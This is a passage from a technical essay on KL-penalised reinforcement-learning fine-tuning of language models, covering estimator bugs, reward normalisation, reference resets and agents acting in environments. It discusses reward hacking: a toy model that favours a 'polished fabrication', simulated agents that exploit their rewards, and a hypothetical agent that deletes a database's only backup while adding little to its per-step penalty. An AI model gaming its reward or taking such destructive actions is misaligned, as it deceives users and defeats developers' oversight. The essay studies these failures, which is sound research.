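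Sampling from the target without training a new network is possible but slow. The filter described earlier gives exact samples, but in the example it accepts only one draw in 188 at β = 1 and one in 969 at β = 0.5. Zhao and colleagues wanted stories that a classifier rated at least 99% likely to be toxic, and finding one by repeatedly sampling from a small story-writing model could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Estimating soft values from samples has the same problem. Ten sampled continuations of the second opening will all be C about 82% of the time, giving an estimate of 2 when the true value is 2.73.

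### Where the analogy weakens

Physicists choose a trial family to make the calculations easy, whereas developers choose a network because it produces good text. That choice determines the family of distributions. Developers can sample from the network and compute the probability of any response, but they have to estimate the average reward from samples.

J is strictly concave in the probabilities, so if the trial family is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, there is a single best policy and no other local maximum. The family with C and D tied together is convex, but a network's family generally isn't. Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their distributions, and the same architecture may be unable to represent a half-and-half mixture of two policies.

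Independent magnets don't form a convex family either, which is why the pair above had two equally good solutions. Blei and colleagues say that variational problems in statistics usually have local optima too. Fine-tuning differs from the magnet example more in how solutions are found. We can find both solutions for two magnets and compare them, but fine-tuning follows a local path from π0 through a space with billions of dimensions, and developers see only where that path ends.

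Some physicists now use flexible, learned trial families. In *Ab initio Canonical Sampling based on Variational Inference*, Castellano, Bottin and colleagues (2022) minimised KL(q‖p), as fine-tuning does, to fit a machine-learned energy function. The atomic arrangements it generated came close to those of a quantum-mechanical calculation that needs much more computation. Earlier methods restricted atoms to bell-shaped distributions around fixed positions. With that family, they overestimated some vibration energies in silicon, did not converge for one high-temperature phase of uranium, and cannot describe liquids.

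The learned family did much better. For three systems with simpler energy functions, Castellano and colleagues also computed the free energy by an independent method, and the two figures agreed to within 1 meV per atom. Two of the three estimates fell slightly below the reference value, which an exact upper bound could not do, so numerical error was about as large as the gap between the two figures. At 2,500 K, 1 meV is about 0.005 nats, which adds up to nearly one nat over 200 atoms. Small errors per token add up over a long response in the same way.

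A language model also has to handle every prompt with the same weights, whereas a physicist fits one trial distribution to one system. Researchers call this sharing amortised optimisation. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) studies it in networks that control simulated robots. The paper uses the term "amortisation gap" for how far the shared network falls short, in a given situation, of the best policy of the same form. In its experiments the gap had only a minor effect on the finished controller's performance, but it hindered exploration during training. Choosing a few joint movements is a much smaller problem than writing text, so these results may not carry over to language models.

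When prompts share one distribution, the average loss can also hide how unevenly it falls across them. Suppose half the prompts are the four-response example, the other half are identical except that D's reward is −6, and the network can only give both kinds the same distribution. D's average reward is then zero, and at β = 1 the best shared policy gives D a probability of 0.06% on every prompt. Its distance to the target is 0.204 nats on the first kind of prompt and 0.003 on the second, an average of 0.10.

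One difference from physics works in favour of fine-tuning. The base model belongs to the trial family, since training starts there, so the best policy in the family has a J at least as high as the base model's. Rearranging that inequality gives

KL(π‖π0) ≤ ( E_π[r] − E_π0[r] ) / β.

This limit holds for any policy that scores at least as well on J as the base model, however far it is from the tilted target. In the restricted example, the policy has moved 0.273 nats and the limit is 0.496. So the limit still applies when the network can't represent π\*, but the policy may not have the target's other properties, such as keeping the base model's proportions among equally rewarded responses.

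### Measured distances

Measuring the distance from a policy to its target requires an estimate of log Z. Zhao and colleagues bound log Z using two averages of r/β. The average over responses drawn from the base model is at most log Z, and the average over responses drawn from the tilted target is at least log Z. In the example at β = 1, these averages are 0.354 and 1.783, and the true value is 0.763. Combining many draws and using a better sampler than the base model narrows the range. However, the upper bound requires at least one exact sample from the target, and there may be no practical way to get one when the target is strongly tilted.

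They applied the method to small models trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, used here to minimise KL(q‖π\*). A 33-million-parameter model trained to write toxic stories ended 0.98 nats from its target. GPT-2 Medium, trained to write one-star reviews, ended 1.04 nats away. In the third task, a single network had to write 15 tokens that led naturally into whichever ten-token ending it was given. Its average distance from the target was 19.37 nats, or about 1.3 per token.

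For comparison, they trained models with distributional policy gradient, which minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(π\*‖q). This method did slightly worse than PPO on the stories when measured by KL(q‖π\*), the quantity that PPO was minimising. It did better on the reviews, at 0.72 nats, although PPO's results there varied so much that the ranking is uncertain. It reached 13.27 nats with the given endings, helped by exact samples from the target, which are easy to obtain for that task. If both methods trained networks of the same form, PPO's network could have represented a policy at least 6 nats closer to the target than the one PPO found, so the limits of the trial family cannot explain why PPO missed it.

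## Whether training minimises the stated objective

A training run can miss the tilted target because it stops too early, its updates are noisy, or its code follows the gradient of a different objective. Several popular open-source implementations have the last of these problems because of a small choice about how to estimate the KL divergence and where to put the estimate.

### Three estimates and two places to put them

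Training code estimates KL(π‖π0) by sampling a response y from the policy and computing a number that stands in for the divergence. Three such numbers are common:

k1 = log( π(y)/π0(y) )

k2 = ½ · ( log( π(y)/π0(y) ) )²

k3 = log( π(y)/π0(y) ) + π0(y)/π(y) − 1

The average of k1 under the policy is KL(π‖π0) by definition. The average of k3 is the same, because π0/π averages to 1 under the policy and cancels the −1. Many developers prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. The average of k2 differs from the divergence but is close to it when the two distributions are similar.

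The code can subtract β times the KL estimate from the reward, treating the estimate as a constant, and then make the usual policy-gradient update, which raises the probability of well-rewarded responses. Or it can add β times the estimate to the loss and differentiate it with respect to the network's weights. Early RLHF systems put k1 in the reward, while group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a 2024 algorithm that many reasoning models use, puts k3 in the loss.

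The two placements are not interchangeable. The policy enters the average E[k] both through the formula for k and through the probabilities of the samples, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π].

Differentiating the estimate as a loss gives only the first term, because the software can't differentiate through sampling. Putting the estimate in the reward gives only the second term. Tang and Munos work out the first term for all three estimates, with responses drawn from the current policy.

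- For k1, the gradient is ∇log π(y). Its average is Σ π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) = ∇Σ π(y), which is zero because probabilities always sum to one. On average the penalty does nothing, whatever β is.
- For k2, the gradient is log(π/π0) · ∇log π. This is also the second term for k1, and since k1's first term is zero, it averages to the whole of ∇KL(π‖π0). The biased estimate has the right gradient.
- For k3, the gradient is (1 − π0/π) · ∇log π. The 1 contributes nothing, as with k1, and the rest averages to −Σ π0(y) · ∇log π(y), which is ∇KL(π0‖π). The penalty runs in the opposite direction.

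When k3 is used as a loss, its expected gradient comes entirely from the term π0/π − 1, which was added to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any constant c leaves the estimate unbiased but changes the expected gradient to c · ∇KL(π0‖π). Tang and Munos therefore call the regularisation incidental and the implementation a bug.

In the insults example, the base model insults 1% of the time and the policy half the time, so the divergence is 1.614 nats. The gradients below are with respect to the policy's log-odds of an insult, and the correct gradient is 1.149.

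| Estimate | Value for a polite reply | Value for an insult | Average | Gradient as a loss | Gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.683 | 3.912 | 1.614 | 0 | 1.149 |
| k2 | 0.233 | 7.652 | 3.943 | 1.149 | 1.855 |
| k3 | 0.297 | 2.932 | 1.614 | 0.490 | 0.659 |

With k3 in the reward, the penalty's gradient is that of KL(π‖π0) − KL(π0‖π). The second divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability of producing a response that the base model sometimes produces approaches zero. Because this divergence is subtracted, the penalty rewards the policy for dropping such responses.

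Code often introduces another error on long responses by differentiating each token's penalty separately, which ignores the effect of an early token on later divergences. In the longer version of the insults example, an insulting opening led to a further 2 nats at the second token. The correct gradient for the opening is then 1.149 + 0.5 = 1.649, and a token-by-token loss omits the 0.5 even when it uses k2. Putting k1 in the reward avoids the error if the code sums k1 over the whole response. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives another unbiased gradient, which averages over all possible next tokens instead of using only the sampled one.

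### The optimum under the opposite penalty

Suppose the training did maximise E[r] − β · KL(π0‖q). Only −β · Σ π0(y) · log(π0(y)/q(y)) has changed from the earlier derivation, and its derivative with respect to q(y) is β · π0(y)/q(y). Setting the derivative of the whole objective to zero gives

r(y) + β · π0(y)/q(y) − λ = 0, so q(y) = β · π0(y) / (λ − r(y)).

The multiplier λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. There is no exponential, so this is not the Boltzmann form.

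In the four-response example at β = 1, λ is 6.0012. The optimum gives A 11.7%, B 5.0%, C 1.2% and D, the polished fabrication, 82.1%, whereas the tilted target gives D 18.8%. They differ because KL(π0‖q) weights each response by its *base* probability. Raising D from 0.1% to 82% therefore has almost no direct effect on the penalty, which comes only from making the other three responses rarer.

| β | D under the tilted target | D under the opposite penalty |
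|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18% | 0.23% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 64.2% |
| 1 | 18.8% | 82.1% |
| 0.5 | 96.9% | 91.1% |

The two penalties nearly agree when β is large, because the policy then stays close to the base model, where the two directions of the divergence are almost equal. At β = 0.5 the order reverses. The opposite penalty is infinite for a policy that gives A, B or C zero probability, so their probabilities shrink only in proportion to β.

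At β = 1, the policy in the right-hand column has an average reward of 5.00 and a KL(π‖π0) of 5.20 nats. Its J is therefore −0.20, compared with 0.354 for the base model. A developer who derived the objective correctly but differentiated k3 would get a policy that scores lower on that objective than the base model. The guarantee that the divergence is at most the gain in reward divided by β, which here is 4.65 nats, also fails.

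This calculation is exact for a single choice. For a response of many tokens, a k3 loss compares next-token distributions after prefixes that the policy wrote, whereas KL(π0‖π) requires prefixes from the base model. Tang and Munos conclude that in this case the k3 loss doesn't follow the gradient of any known divergence between distributions over whole responses.

### What the errors cost in practice

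Whether the direction matters depends on how far the policy moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics with β = 0.001. The k3 loss and the correct gradient reached about the same reward at a given divergence, while the k1 loss needed more divergence to reach the same reward. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that was far from it at the start. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced KL(π‖π0), with the larger model as π0, while the k3 loss made little progress. Whole-sequence gradients reduced the divergence faster than either.

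Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both positions and left out k2. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset, sampling from the current policy, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Configuration | Expected gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| k1 in the loss | zero | unstable in several runs |
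| k3 in the reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | wrong | stable |

A k1 loss should have the same effect as no penalty, and in the stable runs it did. Shah and colleagues suspect that in the unstable runs the term added noise to the gradient, even though its average contribution is zero. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1.

Of the two stable configurations, k1 in the reward produced better models than k3 in the loss. With Qwen at β = 0.05, accuracy was 6.21% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. With Llama, the relative gains were 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on the sciences. Putting either estimate in both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient, and models trained that way also outperformed those trained with k3 in the loss.

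These results support using the correct gradient, but they support the objective itself less strongly. The same β restrains the policy by different amounts in the two configurations, so part of the gap may come from differences in penalty strength. Accuracy also fell as β rose, and in another experiment, on predicting what code does, the run with no penalty scored highest.

None of the four configurations has the correct gradient when training uses old samples. This happens in large systems that generate responses while updating the network, because the responses come from an earlier version of the policy. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on number puzzles in this way, with several degrees of lag. Training was unstable without a penalty, but either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised it, even though the updates did not follow the gradient of J.

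*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives a correction for samples generated by an earlier version of the policy. It multiplies each k3 term by an importance weight, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the earlier version. GRPO omits this weight. Differentiating the weight along with k3 supplies the missing second term of the product rule, so the correction also fixes the direction of the token-level penalty.

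The full method scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO, a well-known variant of GRPO, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With longer responses, it reached 52% on the 2025 problems, compared with 47% for the official Qwen3-4B-Instruct model. But the method also changes the clipping rule and periodically replaces the reference model, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the corrected penalty.

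### Clipping, normalisation, stopping and resetting

Even with the right KL gradient, other parts of the algorithm can change where training ends up.

Clipping probably matters least. PPO and GRPO may use each batch of responses for several updates, and clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability more than, say, 20% away from its value when the batch was sampled. Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because no probability has moved yet. A policy whose full gradient is zero therefore doesn't change, and clipping affects how training reaches a policy more than which policy it reaches. Clipping doesn't replace the penalty, because its limit is measured from the policy that sampled the latest batch, not from the base model. If D rose by 20% per batch, it would go from 0.1% to 82% in 37 batches.

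Reward normalisation does change the destination. GRPO takes a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The subtraction is harmless. The division has the same effect as multiplying β by the standard deviation, which itself depends on the policy. In the four-response example with β = 1 and large groups, training can come to rest only where

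π(y) is proportional to π0(y) · exp( r(y)/σ ),

with σ the standard deviation of the reward under π itself. Two policies satisfy this condition, one with D at 5.2% and one with D at 99.1%. The second is a tipping point. If D becomes slightly more common than that, the rewards vary less, the division magnifies them, and D becomes more common still. So there is no single target, and the outcome depends on the path. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

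Under an idealised update rule that multiplies every probability by exp(η · r) and renormalises, stopping early after n steps without a penalty gives exactly the tilted target for β = 1/(ηn). With ordinary policy gradients, in a model with one adjustable score per response, each score instead changes in proportion to the response's current probability times its advantage over the average reward. At the start of training, B's score rises about 29 times as fast as D's, even though D has six times the reward, so a run that stops very early hardly changes D's score.

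Resetting the reference model removes the fixed anchor. Developers train against the base model, then make the current policy the new reference and continue. If each round reaches its optimum, the second round tilts a distribution that the first has already tilted, so the exponents add. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that after i rounds the optimum is the tilted target for β/i. In the example with β = 2, four rounds take D to 1.6%, 18.8%, 74.3% and 96.9%. No round moves the policy more than 0.75 nats from its latest reference, so a developer who monitored only the penalty would see nothing unusual, but by the end the policy is 6.59 nats from the base model.

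If training always reached the optimum, resetting would therefore be the same as choosing a smaller β. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training models to summarise Reddit posts and using a second reward model to judge the summaries. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resets raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β that they tried matched this. Resets also helped two of the three other models and made almost no difference to the third. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to the path of training, which resets led into flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate. If they are right, the formula for the optimum leaves out something that affected the quality of the summaries.

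### Current practice

Many recent developers avoid these problems by leaving out the penalty, so training has no tilted target to approach. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, reports that GLM-5 drops it to speed up learning and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, also ends with β = 0. Its developers found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

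The source of the reward explains much of this change. Reasoning models often train on problems where a program can check the final answer, which is harder to exploit than a learned reward. Ackermann and colleagues compared a program's checks with another language model's judgments on grade-school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that started at 37.5% accuracy. With the program, the model reached 72.9% without a penalty and 72.4% with one. With the judge, accuracy fell to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty lowered accuracy by about 8 points with the program and raised it by about 4 with the judge. They also cite earlier experiments in which the penalty slowed training and may not have improved the result.

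These recipes still use regularisation, but much of it now limits drift from the *sampling* policy, which generated the training samples, rather than from the base model. Agents that use tools produce long records over many turns, often sampled from an older version of the model, and the generation software can compute slightly different probabilities from the training software. According to Lambert, drift from the sampling policy is now the main cause of failure. In TMax, instabilities grew after 10 turns and did not appear in runs with fewer than 5 turns. Newer methods ignore the gradient from tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the sampling policy and the model being trained.

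In a recent paper, "KL penalty" may also mean a penalty for moving away from the sampling policy, the version of the policy that generated the batch. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) has such a penalty, with β = 0.04. Removing it made training collapse when rewards were sparse. This is evidence that limiting the size of each update helps, but the experiment didn't test closeness to a base model, since its networks were trained from scratch.

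Most of what outsiders know about current practice comes from academic groups and from companies that release their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't normally publish whether they fine-tune their leading models with a KL penalty, what its direction and β are, which model serves as the reference, or how often that reference changes. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the argument for bounded deviation applies to the systems that most people use.

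### Staying close without a penalty

A policy may stay near its starting point even when β is zero. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They compared reinforcement learning, with a binary success reward and no KL penalty, to supervised training on correct answers from other sources. At the same accuracy on the new task, the model trained by reinforcement learning had moved less from its starting point and kept more of the earlier abilities measured by six standard benchmarks.

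The divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. In a small image-classification experiment, a curve based on KL(π0‖π) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and one based on KL(π‖π0), the usual penalty, explained 93%. For the language models, KL(π0‖π) explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues also constructed the training labels that would solve the image task with the least possible divergence, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Divergence is therefore a better explanation of forgetting than any special property of the algorithm.

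This seems to happen because the policy learns from its own samples. In the science task, a method that trained only on the policy's correct responses did about as well as GRPO, which also learns from incorrect ones. Two methods that used responses from other sources moved the policy further from the base model, whether or not they included incorrect examples. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise credits the policy's own data, not KL regularisation, and finds that supervised training also causes much less forgetting if the model generates fresh data at every epoch.

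Shenfeld and colleagues offer a proof that policy gradients converge to the policy closest to the base model among those that always succeed. The proof requires a success-or-failure reward, a family of distributions with a special geometry, and an exact or nearly exact fit at every step. They acknowledge that neural networks generally lack that geometry. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a different result for small gradient steps in a simplified model, where the unpenalised policy collapses onto the successful strategies that were most likely at the start.

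Suppose the base model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. The closest policy that always succeeds keeps the 3-to-1 ratio and is 0.92 nats from the base model. A policy that has collapsed onto the first answer earns the same perfect reward but is 1.20 nats away. The two policies therefore score equally under the objective when β is zero, but any positive β gives the higher score to the one that keeps both answers.

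Even the closest policy that always succeeds can be far from the base model. When success is all or nothing, its distance is −log p nats, the ceiling derived earlier, where p is the base model's success rate. That is 0.69 nats for a problem the base model solves half the time and 6.91 nats for one it solves once in a thousand attempts. The distance is the same if the reward is wrong and accepts only D.

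## When the model acts in an environment

The derivations so far relied on the last of the seven premises, that the model generates everything that counts towards the reward. This premise fails when a model issues commands or talks with users, because programs and people then supply part of the record that determines its reward. Researchers call such a model an agent, and everything outside it that responds to its actions the environment. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on training agents to use a search tool, writes the record as a1, o1, a2, o2, …, where each a is a stretch of the model's text and each o is the tool's reply.

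If h is everything in the record before action a, each step multiplies the record's probability by

π(a | h) · P(o | h, a).

The second factor belongs to the environment and is the same for the policy and the base model, so it cancels in the density ratio. Marino and colleagues use this cancellation to reduce the KL divergence between whole records to a sum of log-ratios over the actions alone. The penalty therefore keeps the same form as before, provided the code leaves out the tool's tokens. A network assigns probabilities to those tokens too, but these probabilities don't affect what the tool returns. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, accordingly passes gradients through the model's tokens and treats tool output as part of the environment.

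The cancellation fails if developers also change the tool. *BRIDGE* notes that the distribution of records depends on the search tool's parameters as well as the model's, so a new search tool can shift the records without adding anything to the penalty.

### A lottery

The optimum changes more than the penalty does. Multiplying each record's base probability by exp(r/β) would still define a tilted target, but this target would favour high-reward records even when the reward came from luck, and so would tilt the environment's probabilities as well as the model's choices.

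Suppose an agent has two actions, and the base model takes each half the time. The safe action always gives a reward of 2. The gamble gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. At β = 1, tilting whole records gives the following.

| Record | Base probability | Reward | exp(r) | Share after tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.33% |
| Gamble, wins | 0.05 | 10 | 22,026 | 99.63% |
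| Gamble, loses | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0.04% |

In the tilted distribution, the agent gambles 99.7% of the time and wins nearly all of those gambles. A real agent can choose to gamble that often, but it can't change its odds of winning. Under the real odds the gamble is worth 1 on average, so the policy that maximises J gives it a weight of 0.5 · exp(1) and gives the other action a weight of 0.5 · exp(2). An agent following that policy gambles 26.9% of the time.

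| Policy | Gambles | Average reward | KL from base, nats | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Penalised optimum | 26.9% | 1.73 | 0.11 | 1.62 |
| Copy of the tilted records | 99.7% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Copying the tilted records is worse than not training at all. The penalised optimum favours the safe action at every β, while record tilting favours the gamble whenever β is below about 6.6. The two differ more as β gets smaller.

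Reinforcement learning with a penalty on the actions aims at the right policy because outcomes occur at their real odds during training. Filtering episodes by reward does not aim at that policy. Suppose a developer runs the base model for 100,000 episodes, keeps each one with probability exp(r − 10), and fine-tunes on those kept. About 5,000 winning gambles, 17 safe episodes and 2 losing gambles remain, so the model learns to gamble 99.7% of the time. For pure text, the same filter produces exact samples from the optimum.

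The difference comes down to one line of a recursion. In both cases the soft value of a history is

W(h) = β · log Σ π0(a | h) · exp(Q(h, a)/β),

where Q(h, a) is the value of taking action a, and the policy tilts the base probabilities by Q as before. The two objectives give different values for Q:

- penalising the model's choices: Q(h, a) = r(h, a) + E[ W(h, a, o) ]
- tilting whole records: Q(h, a) = r(h, a) + β · log E[ exp(W(h, a, o)/β) ]

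Both versions average over the environment's reply o. The version with the plain average is the soft Bellman recursion. In the lottery, it gives the gamble a value of 1, whereas record tilting gives it 7.70. When the model writes everything, there is no reply to average over, so both versions reduce to the soft value used earlier for text.

### Control as inference

Record tilting comes from an established framework called control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a question about probabilities. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) adds to each step an imaginary yes-or-no variable, "this step was optimal", which is true with probability exp(reward). Given that every step was optimal, Bayes' rule makes each record's probability proportional to its original probability times the exponential of its total reward. Levine starts from uniform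 action probabilities and notes that any others can be included in the reward. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) calls his tutorial a key reference and traces the approach to earlier work on optimal control.

This inference gives the penalised optimum when the environment is deterministic. When the environment is random, as Levine explains, it produces optimistic values and risk-seeking behaviour, because a single excellent outcome can outweigh many likely bad ones. Learning that every step was optimal is evidence that the environment's random outcomes were favourable, as well as evidence about the agent's actions. The calculation in effect lets the agent change the probabilities of those outcomes, subject to a penalty.

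The standard fix is to hold the environment's probabilities at their true values and let only the policy vary. Levine shows that this is structured variational inference in which every trial distribution uses the real environment's probabilities. It gives the soft Bellman recursion with plain averages over the environment's outcomes. KL-penalised fine-tuning therefore still minimises relative entropy to a tilted target, but the environment, as well as the network, now limits the available distributions. In the lottery, log Z is 7.01 and the best J is 1.62, so every policy's relative entropy to the target is at least 5.39 nats, however large the network.

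The direction of the divergence therefore matters even for a perfect network. Minimising KL(q‖π\*) over policies in the real environment gives the agent that gambles 26.9% of the time, while minimising KL(π\*‖q) gives the one that gambles 99.7% of the time, as filtering does. The Bayesian reading of the penalty that Korbak and colleagues defend needs the same correction, because the literal posterior over records also gives the agent that gambles 99.7% of the time.

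### Similar actions, different outcomes

An action in an environment can have effects that last long after the model writes it. Suppose an agent deletes the only backup of a database and then behaves exactly as the base model would in that situation. The deletion adds to the KL penalty once, and later steps add nothing, even if the base model would almost never have reached that situation. Averaging the penalty over steps can reduce the deletion's contribution to almost nothing.

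For example, suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, and the base model deletes the backup with probability 0.00001 at each step while the policy does so with probability 0.001. The two probabilities differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the average divergence is 0.0023 nats per step. But the chance that the backup is gone by the end rises from 1% to 63%.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a similar environment to prove that any penalty on the average divergence between action distributions can fail, assuming only that the reward correlates imperfectly with true utility under the base policy. For any such penalty, they construct an environment in which some policy raises the penalised reward but lowers true utility. That policy doubles the base policy's small chance of entering a bad state it can never leave, and spends about a third more time there.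 The average divergence can still be made arbitrarily small if the agent discounts future reward little enough.

The proof relies on averaging. In the backup example, the KL divergence summed over the episode is 2.29 nats. That total does limit how much outcomes can change, because each outcome is a function of the record, and grouping records by outcome cannot increase a KL divergence. The divergence between the two outcome distributions is 2.26 nats, nearly all of the total.

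But the total also counts harmless changes of style, which could add up to 1,000 nats for an agent that writes 20,000 tokens. A budget large enough to allow those changes would easily allow the agent to delete the backup too.

### Penalising where the agent ends up

Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing occupancy measures instead. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state and taking each action there, with later steps discounted. They also replace KL with the χ² divergence, the average under the policy of the density ratio minus one, which grows with the ratio itself and not just its logarithm. If c is the correlation between reward and true utility under the base policy, and σr and σV are their standard deviations there, they prove that

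(gain in V)/σV ≥ (1/c) · [ (gain in r)/σr − √( (1 − c²) · χ² ) ].

The four-response example is a useful check on the bound because, with a single response, the occupancy measure is just the response distribution. The correlation is 0.86. For the tilted target at β = 2, the bound guarantees a gain in true utility of at least 0.11, and the actual gain is 0.13. At β = 1, it allows a loss of up to 0.46, and the actual loss is 0.44. χ² rises from 0.34 at β = 2 to 35.5 at β = 1 because of D, the polished fabrication.

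The formula is hard to apply because designers have to know c. If their sample of base-model responses missed D, they would estimate a correlation of 1, and the formula would give a penalty of zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated control tasks, each with a reward that an agent could exploit:

- In traffic control, the reward is average speed and true utility is shorter commutes. Without a penalty, the autonomous cars block the on-ramps so that the highway flows freely.
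- In pandemic control, the policy sets lockdown levels, and the reward leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- In glucose control, the policy doses insulin for simulated diabetes patients, and the reward puts saving money on insulin ahead of health.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear watered.

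The results below are median true utilities over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
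| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| State-action occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

Glucose control is the clearest case. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy let glucose drift far outside the healthy range, and the action penalties did not improve on the base policy. Occupancy penalties recovered most of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained directly on true utility, which reached −43.4. In traffic, the occupancy penalties had only a small advantage. A version that compared only states did no better there than the action penalties. With χ² it scored −2.18, barely above the base policy, and with KL its results varied greatly between runs. In pandemic control, however, the states-only version did best.

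These figures somewhat overstate how well every method would perform in practice, because a developer who can't observe true utility can't use it to pick the best penalty strength. Occupancy penalties seemed to work over a wider range of strengths. But they are harder to implement, because nobody can compute the occupancy divergence directly for tasks of this size. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and used its output as the penalty.

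Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the policy against the worst true utility consistent with the assumed correlation. Their objective resembles the earlier one but subtracts the square of the policy's standardised reward from χ², which gives a slightly tighter bound. They report better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method across five environments. They also point out that the correlation does not constrain true utility in states the base policy never visits, so utility there could be arbitrarily bad.

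### Language agents

Laidlaw and colleagues also ran a chatbot experiment, using a large reward model as a stand-in for true utility. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent in that experiment because the episode ends after the model writes one response. They expect the penalties to differ when developers train language models over many turns or with tools.

Recent work on such agents still often uses the action penalty. *TRACE* describes a KL-regularised objective as common. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) includes a reference policy for the same purpose in training a search agent that another language model grades. *Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops the penalty and reports comparable performance, but its agents have 1.5 billion parameters and make at most one tool call, so errors have little chance to build up.

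Evidence from longer tasks suggests that single steps are a poor guide to an agent's overall behaviour. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that the gains from training come mainly from carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, not from consistently better individual actions. Because the paper compares the quality of actions and not their divergence, it supports the case for occupancy penalties only indirectly.

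The penalty's effect also depends on which situations developers measure it in. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, shows that when β is large, measuring it in the situations the base policy reaches gives nearly the same result as measuring it in those the fine-tuned policy reaches, because the fine-tuned policy stays close to the base. With a small β, measuring it in the base policy's situations would barely constrain what an agent does after deleting the backup, since the base model so rarely reaches that point.

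To use an occupancy penalty on a language agent, designers must also decide what counts as a state. If the state is the whole record, the environment's probabilities cancel as before, and the occupancy KL is the discounted sum of the action divergences, which still includes harmless changes of style. The method adds something new only if the state is a coarser description, such as which files exist and who has access to them. Designers then have to list in advance everything that matters. If they leave out the emails the agent has sent, a penalty on states alone doesn't limit changes in what the agent writes to people.

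## Whether the tilted target is the right aim

Suppose a network can represent the tilted target, training finds it, and no environment prevents the policy from matching it. Each response y then has probability proportional to π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Designers still need a reason to want those probabilities, and the derivation doesn't give one. It starts from the penalised objective, so anyone who doubts that objective has just as much reason to doubt its optimum.

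### The Bayesian argument

Korbak and colleagues justify the tilted target without starting from the objective. They argue that maximising reward alone makes a model collapse onto its highest-reward response and lose the variety it learned from text. Designers should instead, they say, treat the base model as a prior over which responses are plausible before any reward is considered, and exp(r/β) as the likelihood of some evidence about each response. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two to give a posterior, which is the tilted target, so on this account the KL penalty turns reward maximisation into inference.

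They also compare training methods, and say that reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, while methods that minimise the divergence from a chosen target work well even when they aren't reinforcement learning. Their main example is generative distributional control, which minimises the divergence in the opposite direction. They conclude that the penalty works because it makes the model match a distribution. The claim about degeneration is dated, since many of the recent recipes that Lambert describes leave the penalty out. The success of the other methods shows that it helps to have a target distribution, but it would support many other targets equally well.

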